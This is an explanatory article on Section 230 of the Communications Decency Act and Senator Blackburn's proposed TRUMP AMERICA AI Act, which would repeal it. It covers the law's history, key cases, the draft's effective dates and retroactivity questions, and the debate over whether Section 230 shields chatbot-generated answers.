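# Section 230 and AI in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft

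## What Section 230 says and where the draft came from

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230) is a provision of US federal law that shields websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over material their users post. It was enacted in 1996 and grew out of two libel suits. On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the text of a proposed law on artificial intelligence, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. One of its 17 titles would repeal Section 230 entirely. Most of the other titles deal with AI, but the repeal title doesn't mention it, and lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

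### The law before 1996

Defamation law has long distinguished between publishers and distributors of other people's words. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In the early 1990s, it was unclear which category online services belonged to.

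CompuServe, one of the early online services, gave subscribers access to forums, databases and publications such as Rumorville, a daily newsletter from an outside company. Cubby, Inc., which ran a competing publication called Skuttlebut, sued CompuServe for libel, business disparagement and unfair competition over statements in Rumorville, as Samson recounts in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York ruled for CompuServe on every claim. An independent contractor managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it went up. The court found, in a passage that the Digital Media Law Project reproduces, that CompuServe had no more editorial control over the newsletter than "a public library, book store, or newsstand". That made CompuServe a distributor, liable only for what it knew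 or should have known.

Unlike its competitor CompuServe, Prodigy moderated what its users posted. It advertised itself as a family-oriented network, ran software that screened postings for offensive language, and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, and its president of criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Prodigy pointed out that users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to read before they appeared. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher, because its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than CompuServe faced.

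The judge did not think he was changing much. He wrote that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, and that if customers wanted a moderated service, the market would pay Prodigy for the added legal risk. Prodigy never paid damages for the posts under his ruling. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, reported that Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned.

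By then the decision had alarmed Congress. Together, the two cases meant that a service was legally safer if it ignored what its users wrote than if it tried to moderate it. Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, called the ruling against Prodigy in *Stratton Oakmont* "backward" on the House floor. He and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an amendment titled "Online Family Empowerment", which became law in February 1996, largely unchanged, as Section 230. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a Congressional Research Service overview, quotes the conference report on the bill, in which negotiators from both chambers named overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. Cox said the section was also meant to keep the federal government from regulating content on the internet.

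The amendment was part of the Communications Decency Act, which was meant to keep indecent material away from children. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of the act's central provisions as unconstitutional but left Section 230 in place.

### The two protections

The official heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, still reflects that history. But most of the section's force comes from a single sentence in subsection (c)(1), which does not mention blocking or screening. Under that sentence, no provider or user of an interactive computer service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A court therefore cannot treat a website as the publisher of something a visitor wrote, as it could treat a newspaper that printed it.

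Section 230 defines an *interactive computer service* as any information service, system or access software provider that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have read this broadly, and Brannon and Holmes list rulings that apply it to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, as well as to broadband companies, web hosts, libraries and employers who provide computer access. The definition of "access software provider", which Congress wrote long before chatbots could summarize text on request, covers makers of tools that filter, search, organize or translate content, or that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it.

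An *information content provider* is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of material that reaches people through the internet. A company can be both a service and a content provider at once. A newspaper's website, for example, is a service for its readers' comments and a content provider for its own articles, so (c)(1) protects it only for the comments. Because the definition includes the words "in part," a company can lose protection for content even if it didn't write all of it.

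Subsection (c)(2) rules out civil liability for restricting access, in good faith, to material that a service considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material. A second clause covers those who provide others with filtering tools, such as makers of parental-control software.

Courts have used (c)(1) to dismiss suits over posts a service removed as well as posts it left up, as Brannon and Holmes show. Some judges have nonetheless described (c)(1) as the rule for posts a service leaves up and (c)(2) as the rule for posts it removes. Because (c)(1) doesn't require good faith, a service that deletes a post can sometimes win without anyone examining why it did so.

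Subsection (e) lists the exceptions. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors can charge a website under a federal criminal statute. It does not limit or expand intellectual property law, so copyright holders can sue platforms. Courts disagree about whether this exception covers state intellectual property laws. Section 230 also does not affect communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, the only exception it has added for a new kind of claim since 1996.

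States may enforce any law consistent with Section 230, but nobody may bring a claim under a state law that conflicts with it. Negligence, defamation and product liability, the claims an injured person is most likely to bring against a technology company, are mostly matters of state law, and they fail where (c)(1) applies.

### The three-part test

Courts have turned (c)(1) into three questions, which Brannon and Holmes set out as follows:

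1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim seek to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim arise from information that another information content provider supplied?

Section 230(c)(1) is a defense only if the answer to all three questions is yes, as the Congressional Research Service also explains in *How Broad A Shield?*. If that defense fails, the plaintiff still has to prove the underlying claim.

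Suppose a member of a gardening forum falsely writes that a local nursery sells stolen plants. The nursery can sue the member. If it sues the forum, the court should dismiss the case, because the forum is an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher of the accusation, and someone else wrote the words. If the forum's own staff had added a note above the post reading "Confirmed: these people are thieves", the nursery could sue the forum over the note, because the forum wrote it. If the forum deletes the post and the member sues, the forum can invoke (c)(2), and perhaps (c)(1) as well. Section 230 also protects ordinary users. In another legal note, the Congressional Research Service gives the example of a person who retweets a defamatory tweet without comment and would probably escape liability along with Twitter.

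The second question has caused far more trouble than the first, starting with the first federal appeals court decision on the provision, *Zeran v. America Online*, in 1997. An unidentified user had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to America Online, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one appeared. He argued that even if Section 230 had abolished publisher liability online, the old rule for distributors survived, so a service that knew about a harmful post had to act.

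The court disagreed. It reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about. Under that reading, the law Congress passed to reverse *Stratton Oakmont* also eliminated the milder rule from *Cubby*, under which CompuServe had won. Other federal appeals courts largely followed. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that they may have been wrong to do so, since the law's text mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors.

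It is harder to tell whether Section 230 bars claims about a product's design. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by a girl who had met her attacker through MySpace. She argued that the site had failed to adopt basic safety measures, but the court held that this was another way of blaming MySpace for publishing the messages between them. In 2021 a different appeals court let a suit proceed against the maker of Snapchat over a "speed filter" that allegedly encouraged users to drive recklessly fast. The court reasoned that the claim treated the company as the manufacturer of a defective product, and that the company could have fixed the defect without changing anything its users wrote. Plaintiffs who can frame their case as a claim about a defective product may get past Section 230 even if Congress doesn't repeal it.

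The third question, about whose content it is, is the difficult one for AI, since no other user types a chatbot's answer.

Much of Section 230's value to companies is that a defendant with a good argument under the law can usually end a case early, often before the plaintiff has obtained any internal documents. Supporters consider this the law's purpose, because a small forum cannot afford a trial even if it would win. Early dismissal is also what opponents consider the law's main harm. A resolution before the California legislature includes the complaint that dismissals have kept the public from learning how platforms design their products, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026).

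### Where the draft came from

The AI draft began as a response to a dispute about state law. By late 2025 a number of states had passed AI laws, and President Trump wanted a single national standard to replace them. On December 11, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and two White House advisers to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state laws. He told the advisers to leave certain state laws in place, including those on child safety. He called for a "minimally burdensome" framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The order does not mention Section 230.

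Eight days later Blackburn published a plan she described as putting the order into law. Her version of Trump's list was the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. In the bill's name, TRUMP stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance" and AMERICA AI for "Advancing Machine Intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025) released only a summary, without bill text, in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and she said she looked forward to introducing the bill in the new year.

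That December summary, the first *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, proposed changing Section 230 but not repealing it. The sixth of its 26 sections would have "reformed" the law in two ways. The more substantial change was a "Bad Samaritan" exception, which would have stripped civil immunity from platforms that purposely solicit or facilitate user content that violates federal criminal law. The other would have required services to tell users that parental controls are available for purchase, a duty much like one Congress added to Section 230 in 1998. Neither change had any obvious bearing on chatbots.

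By March, the draft had replaced the exception with a repeal of Section 230. Roll Call, in *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, traced the new language to a separate bill from Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that would end Section 230 two years after enactment. Blackburn was already a sponsor of that bill in December, when her own AI plan proposed only to amend the law. The repeal thus came out of a long-running campaign against social media companies, which partly explains why it contains nothing about AI.

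Much of the draft was borrowed from other bills by members of both parties. Roll Call identified Blackburn's own Kids Online Safety Act, a measure on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, several bills by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and one by Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would treat AI systems as products. The draft is 291 pages long, and the law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed in the United States.

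The March *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Blackburn's office covers all 17 titles in four pages. Its entire entry for Title III is "Sunsets Section 230." Three other titles directly concern lawsuits against AI companies. Title I would place a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. Title V would set rules for chatbots and AI companions that children use. Title VII would let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private individuals sue AI developers over defective design, missing warnings and similar faults.

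The remaining titles range widely:

- Title IV is the Kids Online Safety Act, and applies to social media and other platforms.
- Titles II and XI would require reports on jobs lost to AI and agreements to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers.
- Titles VI, IX and X cover federal testing of advanced AI systems, research partnerships and shared computing resources.
- Titles VIII and XVI are aimed at political bias, through outside audits and through rules on which language models federal agencies may buy.
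- Titles XII to XV deal with digital replicas, copyright and the labeling of AI-generated material.
- Title XVII contains the closing provisions. One of them would preserve generally applicable laws that happen to reach AI, and another would bring the Act into force 180 days after enactment unless a title sets its own date.

The extent of White House support for the draft is uncertain. A source told Axios (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026) that Blackburn had been working with the administration on the draft and expected the negotiation to continue. Blackburn said at a Senate hearing on the day of the release that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", as a guideline for where discussion might start. When Roll Call asked the White House, a spokesperson mentioned productive conversations with legislators but did not directly address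 her proposal.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) presented the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress circulates for comment before formally introducing it. It has no bill number, committee or legal force. Drafters still format it as a finished bill, including the stock wording that a senator "introduced" it, but Blackburn had not introduced hers as of March 18.

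## What the draft would repeal, and when

Title III of Blackburn's discussion draft (2026) fills about five of its 291 pages. One sentence repeals Section 230. The rest is ten "conforming amendments", which adjust other federal laws that refer to Section 230, and a clause that delays the change for two years. Title III makes no exception for small websites, particular kinds of lawsuit or any technology, including AI.

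The draft would repeal both of Section 230's protections, (c)(1) for other people's content and (c)(2) for good-faith removals, along with the list of exceptions to them. It would also end the duty in subsection (d) to tell customers that parental controls are available.

### The bill it came from

Title III is a copy of the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (S. 3546), which Senator Lindsey Graham introduced on December 17, 2025. Five Democrats and four other Republicans, including Blackburn, cosponsored it. The two texts contain the same repealing sentence, ten conforming amendments in the same order, and the same two-year delay. They differ only in numbering, one section heading, and the short title, where "title" replaces "Act".

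Graham's bill was aimed at social media companies, and some of its sponsors meant the delay as a bargaining tool. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (Senator Durbin's office, 2025) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, describing the industry's choice as "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever." Senator Richard Durbin likewise said the deadline would force the companies to negotiate. Under this plan, Congress would use the two years to pass a replacement that the companies could accept. But neither Graham's bill nor Blackburn's draft requires Congress to consider a replacement or describes what one should contain. If Congress did nothing, Section 230 would end.

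### The changes to other laws

Most of the conforming amendments are technical. Several federal laws, including laws on obscenity, online gambling, alcohol shipments and the privacy of judges' personal information, use Section 230's definition of "interactive computer service", which the repeal would remove. Title III therefore copies the definition word for word into section 223 of the Communications Act, which deals with obscene and harassing communications, and amends the other laws to refer to it there. It does not move the definition of "information content provider", because that definition mainly served to mark the limit of Section 230's protection.

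The term "interactive computer service" would thus survive, but meeting its definition would give a company no protection. The draft's definition of an AI chatbot, in its opening section, begins with "any interactive computer service or software application". After the repeal, that phrase would only help decide which products the chatbot rules cover.

Two of the amendments could have practical effects. The first, in Title III, would strike 28 U.S.C. 4102(c), which bars US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service unless the person trying to collect shows that the judgment is consistent with Section 230. The provision is part of the SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to stop people from winning libel cases abroad, under laws less protective of speech, and then collecting the money through American courts.

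Suppose a foreign court orders an American forum to pay damages for a user's comment. Today the forum could resist collection by showing that Section 230 would have protected it in an American court. After the repeal, it would have to rely on the rest of the SPEECH Act, which would still require a foreign judgment to meet First Amendment and basic fair-procedure standards. Some judgments that are now unenforceable would probably meet those standards, because the First Amendment doesn't give a service the near-automatic protection for users' posts that Section 230 does.

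The second change affects companies that host other people's material. Federal law requires producers of sexually explicit images to keep records of performers' ages, but exempts companies that merely store or transmit the images without selecting or altering them. Under the current exemption, deleting material in a manner consistent with Section 230(c) does not count as selection or alteration. The Controlled Substances Act has the same provision in its rules on selling drugs online. Title III would remove both provisions. A prosecutor could then argue that a host that deleted some posts had "selected" the ones it left up, a smaller version of the problem Prodigy faced in 1995. The statutes would no longer rule out that argument, though a court might still reject it.

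### From a narrow exception to a full repeal

Two days after Graham introduced his bill, Blackburn published her own AI plan, which would have amended Section 230 rather than repealed it. Section 6 of the December section-by-section summary presented its changes as a way to encourage tools that let parents block and filter online material. It included a "Bad Samaritan" exception for platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit content that breaks federal criminal law. The name plays on the heading of Section 230(c), which refers to protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking.

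The exception would have left most of the law intact. Since prosecutors can already charge websites, it would have mattered mainly to victims seeking damages. It covered only purposeful conduct, so a site could have lost its protection for inviting drug dealers to advertise, but not for carelessly failing to notice their advertisements. The nursery in the earlier example, falsely accused of selling stolen plants, would still have had no case against the gardening forum, since defamation is not a federal crime. Under the March draft, the nursery could sue the forum once the repeal took effect, but it would still have to prove its claim under state libel law.

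The December plan would also have added a notice about parental controls. The March version deletes the existing notice, but Title IV would require many platforms to provide their own parental tools.

Blackburn's office did not explain the switch when it released the draft. Its March announcement lists "Sunsets Section 230" under the heading "Protecting Children" without further comment, and the accompanying summary adds no explanation. In her December statement supporting Graham's bill, Blackburn gave a different reason for repeal, saying that large technology companies had "hidden behind the outdated shield of Section 230 to censor conservative voices". That reason does not explain why her AI plan from the same week stopped short of repeal.

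AI liability is an unlikely explanation for the move from amending Section 230 to repealing it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the repeal would make the draft's lawsuits against AI developers viable. But the December plan included those lawsuits in nearly the same words while only amending Section 230. Under the March draft, people could also start bringing them a year and a half before the repeal took effect.

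### When each part would start

The draft's general rule is a start 180 days after enactment, but several provisions set their own dates. Any calendar is hypothetical, since Senator Blackburn's office (2026) was still calling the text a discussion draft on April 22, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the main dates would be these:

| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
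| January 1, 2027 | Copyright owners could subpoena AI developers for records of the works used in training (Title XIII) |
| June 30, 2027 | The duty of care for chatbot developers (Title I), the chatbot rules on minors (Title V), the new claims against AI developers (Title VII) and the rules on digital replicas (Title XII) |
| January 1, 2028 | Platforms would have to offer an alternative to feeds based on data that users had not supplied for that purpose (Title IV, Subtitle B) |
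| July 1, 2028 | The Kids Online Safety Act's duties for platforms (Title IV, Subtitle A) |
| January 1, 2029 | The repeal of Section 230 (Title III), and a requirement that makers of AI content tools let users label what they create (Title XIV) |

The clause that delays the repeal is slightly ambiguous. It postpones "the amendments made by this section", but the key sentence of Title III repeals a law and does not expressly amend one. A lawyer could argue that the delay covers only the ten conforming amendments, so the repeal itself would follow the general rule and take effect on June 30, 2027. A court would probably disagree, because removing one section of the Communications Act amends that act, and the literal reading would leave other laws referring to a missing definition for 18 months. Durbin's office also described the identical clause in Graham's bill as a two-year delay of the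 repeal. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the word "repeal" to the clause.

### Section 230 during the gap

The new claims against AI developers and Section 230 would both be in force between June 30, 2027 and January 1, 2029. This overlap raises the question of whether a developer sued under Title VII during that period could still plead Section 230, for example if a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine in March 2028 and the user who took it sued that summer.

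A developer could raise Section 230(c)(1) as a defense to a federal product liability claim, because the provision is not limited to claims under state law. In 2008, a federal appeals court applied it to a claim against Craigslist under the Fair Housing Act, a federal statute. None of the exceptions in subsection (e) covers federal product liability claims, which didn't exist when Congress wrote the exceptions. The defense's success would depend on whether someone other than the developer had supplied the dangerous advice, and lawyers disagree about that.

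Title VII of the draft does not bar the developer from raising the Section 230 defense, though Congress could add language that does. Sections 731 to 734 set out who may sue, when a deployer is liable in a developer's place, how long claimants have to file, and how the title affects state law, but they do not mention Section 230.

Two other titles do mention Section 230. Section 422 says that nothing in the Kids Online Safety subtitle expands, limits or alters Section 230. Section 1202, on digital replicas, classifies its new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230(e)(2), so a platform could not use Section 230 as a defense against a claim that it hosted an unauthorized replica. A developer sued under Title VII could cite Section 1202 to argue that the drafters knew how to make Section 230 inapplicable and chose not to do so for AI products.

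Both clauses would become pointless in 2029 because the law they refer to would no longer exist. Title III strikes a similar clause, on old sound recordings, from copyright law because the repeal would make it unnecessary, yet nine titles later the draft adds the one on digital replicas. This suggests that the drafters assembled the titles from separate bills without fully reconciling them, which weakens any argument that Title VII's silence was deliberate.

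The developer has the better argument that Section 230 would still block some Title VII claims until 2029. A claimant might respond that Title VII is newer and more specific than Section 230, and that it says a developer "shall be liable" when the claimant proves the required facts. But courts are reluctant to find that a new statute has overridden an old one without saying so if both can operate together, and these two can. Section 230 would block only the claims that treat a company as the publisher of someone else's content, leaving Title VII to cover the rest. A Congress that kept Section 230 in force until 2029 also presumably meant it to work until then.

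Title V would make it a federal crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. Section 230 would offer no defense to those charges even before its repeal took effect, because it has never limited federal criminal law.

A clause in section 1701 protects generally applicable laws, such as the common law, from the new Act but not from Section 230. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concludes that the clause may leave substantial room for state laws on consumer protection, bias audits and transparency. Until 2029, though, Section 230 could still defeat a state negligence claim that treated a company as the publisher of third-party content, as it can now.

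### Harm before the repeal date

The injured user might wait to sue until March 2029, two months after the repeal of Section 230, over advice the chatbot gave while the law was in force. Title III doesn't specify whether the repeal applies to harm that happened before it took effect, to lawsuits filed before then, or to neither.

When Congress leaves such a gap, courts apply a presumption from the Supreme Court's decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A new law normally does not apply to past events if it would take away rights that someone had when they acted, or increase their liability for what they did. In *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. United States ex rel. Schumer* (1997), Congress had abolished a defense that contractors could raise in certain suits accusing them of defrauding the government. The Court applied the presumption and refused to apply the change to earlier conduct.

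Repealing Section 230 would also remove a defense. By that reasoning, the developer could probably still invoke Section 230 in 2029 if sued over advice its chatbot gave in 2028, and so could a company whose case was pending on the day of the repeal.

The injured user would have two main replies. First, the user could argue that the repeal would surprise nobody, since companies would have had two years' warning. That is true, but a warning that their protection ended on January 1, 2029 implies that they had it until then. Second, the user could argue that Section 230 is a rule about which lawsuits people may file. Part of it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under a conflicting state law, and by March 2029 that rule would no longer exist. Courts apply procedural rules to past events more readily than they apply rules about liability.

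The same words mattered in *Zeran*. Kenneth Zeran sued America Online after Section 230 became law, over false advertisements that appeared in 1995, before Congress passed it. The appeals court applied the new protection anyway, partly because Congress had barred people from bringing such claims, whenever the events took place. Title III has no comparable wording for removing the protection. The sentence that bars people from bringing claims also forbids courts from imposing liability, and the *Landgraf* presumption preserves that kind of protection.

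A more recent ruling also helps defendants here, although it hurt them in other ways. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026), a prominent supporter of Section 230, attacked the decision in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* because he considers early dismissal the law's true benefit. For the transition, though, the ruling makes it harder to argue that Section 230 is merely procedural. If Section 230 determines whether a company is liable, repealing it afterward increases the company's liability for past conduct.

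The new claims in Title VII raise a similar question about past harm. Title VII is based on the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Durbin introduced with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025. Section 501 of that bill covered any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm had already happened, and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, confirms that reading. The draft omits section 501, which may have been routine editing, since the larger bill has its own effective-date clause. Without section 501, the presumption against retroactivity would probably keep people from using Title VII over harm that occurred before the title took effect, and they would have to rely on state law. The digital replica title expressly covers only conduct after the date of enactment.

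Disputes about the old law could continue for years. Title VII gives claimants four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and that period doesn't run while a claimant is under 18. A child who was 12 when a chatbot harmed them in 2028 could sue as late as 2038, and the court might have to decide, nine years after the repeal, whether Section 230 applied.

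Some cases would straddle the repeal date. A user might post a libel in December 2028 that a forum leaves up through the following spring, or a model released in 2028 might give its first dangerous answer in 2029. The model's developer would have little claim to the old protection, because Section 230 concerns the publication of content, and nobody had published that answer before the repeal. The forum's case is less clear, because it could argue that publication happened when the post first appeared, while the person libeled could answer that the forum chose to keep it online after the law changed.

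## Whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes

Repealing Section 230 would take a defense away from AI companies only if they have it now. Whether they have it for a claim over a chatbot's answer depends mostly on the third question in the courts' test, whether the information came from "another information content provider". If ChatGPT answers a question with a false accusation, the other provider could be the user who asked or the people whose writing the model learned from, or there may be no other provider.

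As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. In the closest ruling, the court ruled against a company whose AI tool scammers had used to produce advertisements. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 also think it doesn't cover chatbots. The case for protection is strongest where a chatbot repeats what someone else wrote and weakest where it makes something up.

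### The case against protection

The argument against protection starts from the wording of (c)(1), which covers only third-party content. Both sides accept this limit but disagree about whether a chatbot's answer counts as third-party content.

Opponents of protection say Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's answers because the model composes them. A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, much of it from the internet. It then builds a reply by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and doesn't normally copy a stored passage. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the same prompt can produce different replies. Some replies contain "hallucinations", such as claims that appear nowhere in the training data. If a chatbot makes an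 accusation that nobody else has made, it is hard to name another person who provided it.

The next step in the argument is to show that the company is responsible for the model's words. The definition of an information content provider helps, because it covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the material.

A company might argue that the chatbot itself should count as the provider because the company cannot predict what its model will write. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, considers that possibility and says it would cause problems. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that protecting AI companies from libel claims would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". In an ordinary Section 230 case, the injured person can sue whoever wrote the post, although anonymous posters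 can be impossible to find. With a chatbot, there might be no human author to sue.

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both applied this reasoning to chatbots. Cox told The Washington Post for *AI chatbots won't enjoy tech's legal shield, Section 230 authors say* (March 2023) that, to be protected, a service must not have contributed to creating the content, and that when ChatGPT creates something illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden agreed and didn't consider it a close question. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after they passed it, so neither statement would settle a case, though Cox's reasoning follows the statutory definition closely.

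Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised the subject a month earlier, during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which would be content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". He then said "Let's assume that's right" and used the assumption to frame a question about recommendations, though the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren't protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says* treated the remark as a conclusion. The Court later resolved the case without ruling on Section 230.

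The verbs Gorsuch used come from the statute's definition of an access software provider, which lists things a company's software can do while the company still counts as an interactive computer service. Writing poetry isn't on the list, but that gives only limited support to the case against protection, because the list determines who is a service, and a company can be both a service and a content provider. The list also helps AI companies argue for protection because it includes digesting, reorganizing and translating content. Those verbs fairly describe what a chatbot does when it condenses a web page accurately.

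### The case for protection

In a March 2023 article on the website Techdirt, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at a technology industry group, made the fullest early case that Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. She wrote that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input". It produces nothing until somebody types a prompt, and it draws its reply from text that other people published. She compared chatbots to search engines, which also run a user's words through an algorithm and return material derived from other people's pages. Federal appeals courts have held that Section 230 protects search engines from claims over their results.

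Autocomplete is a closer comparison, because a search engine also predicts words when it suggests the rest of a query. Two federal trial courts have held that Section 230 covers these suggestions. In one of the cases, a search for a woman's name produced a suggestion pairing it with the drug Levitra. The courts reasoned that such suggestions showed only that other websites and users had already made the connection.

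OpenAI made a related argument about authorship in a libel case, without invoking Section 230. It said the "content" of a ChatGPT conversation includes the user's prompts as well as the model's output.

Supporters of protection also describe the model as a neutral tool. In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Facebook did not become a content provider when its algorithms matched users with posts by the militant group Hamas, because the algorithms applied the same objective factors to all content. A language model likewise predicts the next word by the same process, whatever the text says. At oral argument in the Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas asked why YouTube should lose its protection over an algorithm that worked the same way for cooking videos and terrorist videos. Eric Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, answered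 that the statute contains no neutrality test and that a court should apply the elements of the defense, one of which is that someone else created the content.

Some lawyers expect Section 230 to protect chatbot output, based more on how courts have applied the law than on its text. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that, according to the general argument, courts have stretched the law as far as they can to protect platforms and will keep doing so. The history since *Zeran* gives that prediction some support, but several recent decisions have gone against platforms, including the 2021 ruling on Snapchat's speed filter.

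Miers has since changed her position. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown that chatbots are "tightly controlled" systems that express their developers' own editorial choices. In her view, that makes the companies at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. She would prefer that Congress create a new immunity for generative AI, partly because she thinks it is hard to justify blaming a company when a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

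### Roommates.com and the material contribution test

Most courts use the material contribution test to decide whether a service helped develop a piece of content. Under that test, according to a Congressional Research Service guide, a service loses its protection if it is responsible for what makes the content illegal. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008.

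Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. To join, users had to choose from set answers about their sex, sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to state their preferences about other people on the same points. The site used the answers to decide which listings each person would see. It also offered a blank comment box, where some users asked for housemates of a particular race or religion. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that all of this broke housing discrimination laws.

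The court held that Roommates.com had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content in the listings, because it required users to supply that information and built its search and email systems around it. Section 230 therefore didn't apply to that content. It did protect the company for the blank box, where the site published whatever users chose to write and did nothing to encourage discriminatory comments. The court compared the box to an ordinary search engine, a neutral tool that doesn't contribute to any discrimination when somebody uses it to look for a "white roommate".

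The judges also discussed editing, and their reasoning applies well to AI. A website keeps its protection if it corrects a user's spelling or trims a post for length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal a work of art, because that edit turns an innocent sentence into a libel.

Roommates.com won in the end. In 2012 the same appeals court held that the housing discrimination laws don't cover a person's choice of roommate.

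A year after the *Roommates.com* ruling, a federal appeals court in Denver applied similar reasoning to content that the defendant hadn't written. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold confidential telephone records, which it paid outside researchers to obtain. The company argued that the researchers were the content providers. The court held that Accusearch was one too, because it had sought out records that were illegal to disclose. Under the ruling, a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it specifically encourages what is offensive about it.

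These two decisions weaken the argument from users' prompts. Roommates.com's users answered questions the site asked, whereas a chatbot company's own model answers the user's questions. A person who types "Who is the dentist on Elm Street?" has contributed nothing unlawful to a reply that calls her a thief. A user who asks for an invented story about her stealing has contributed to the libel, but that doesn't by itself restore the company's protection, because a piece of content can have more than one provider.

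The argument from training data has a different weakness, because it would also apply to people. Volokh observes that human speech also rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and nobody thinks this makes someone else the author of a libel. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer whose firm represents a plaintiff suing Google over AI output, relies on the same point. Section 230 applies only if another person provided the disputed information, not just the vocabulary. The autocomplete rulings fit this reading, because the courts believed that other people really had connected the plaintiff's name with the suggested words.

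Calling the model a neutral tool doesn't support immunity if the model's output contains the unlawful part. The search engine and the blank box in *Roommates.com* were neutral because they found or displayed what other people had written. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could skip the question of neutrality if it concluded that the AI company had created the output. Chatbots' neutrality is also debatable, because companies train them to adopt a certain tone, refuse some requests and follow standing instructions that users never see.

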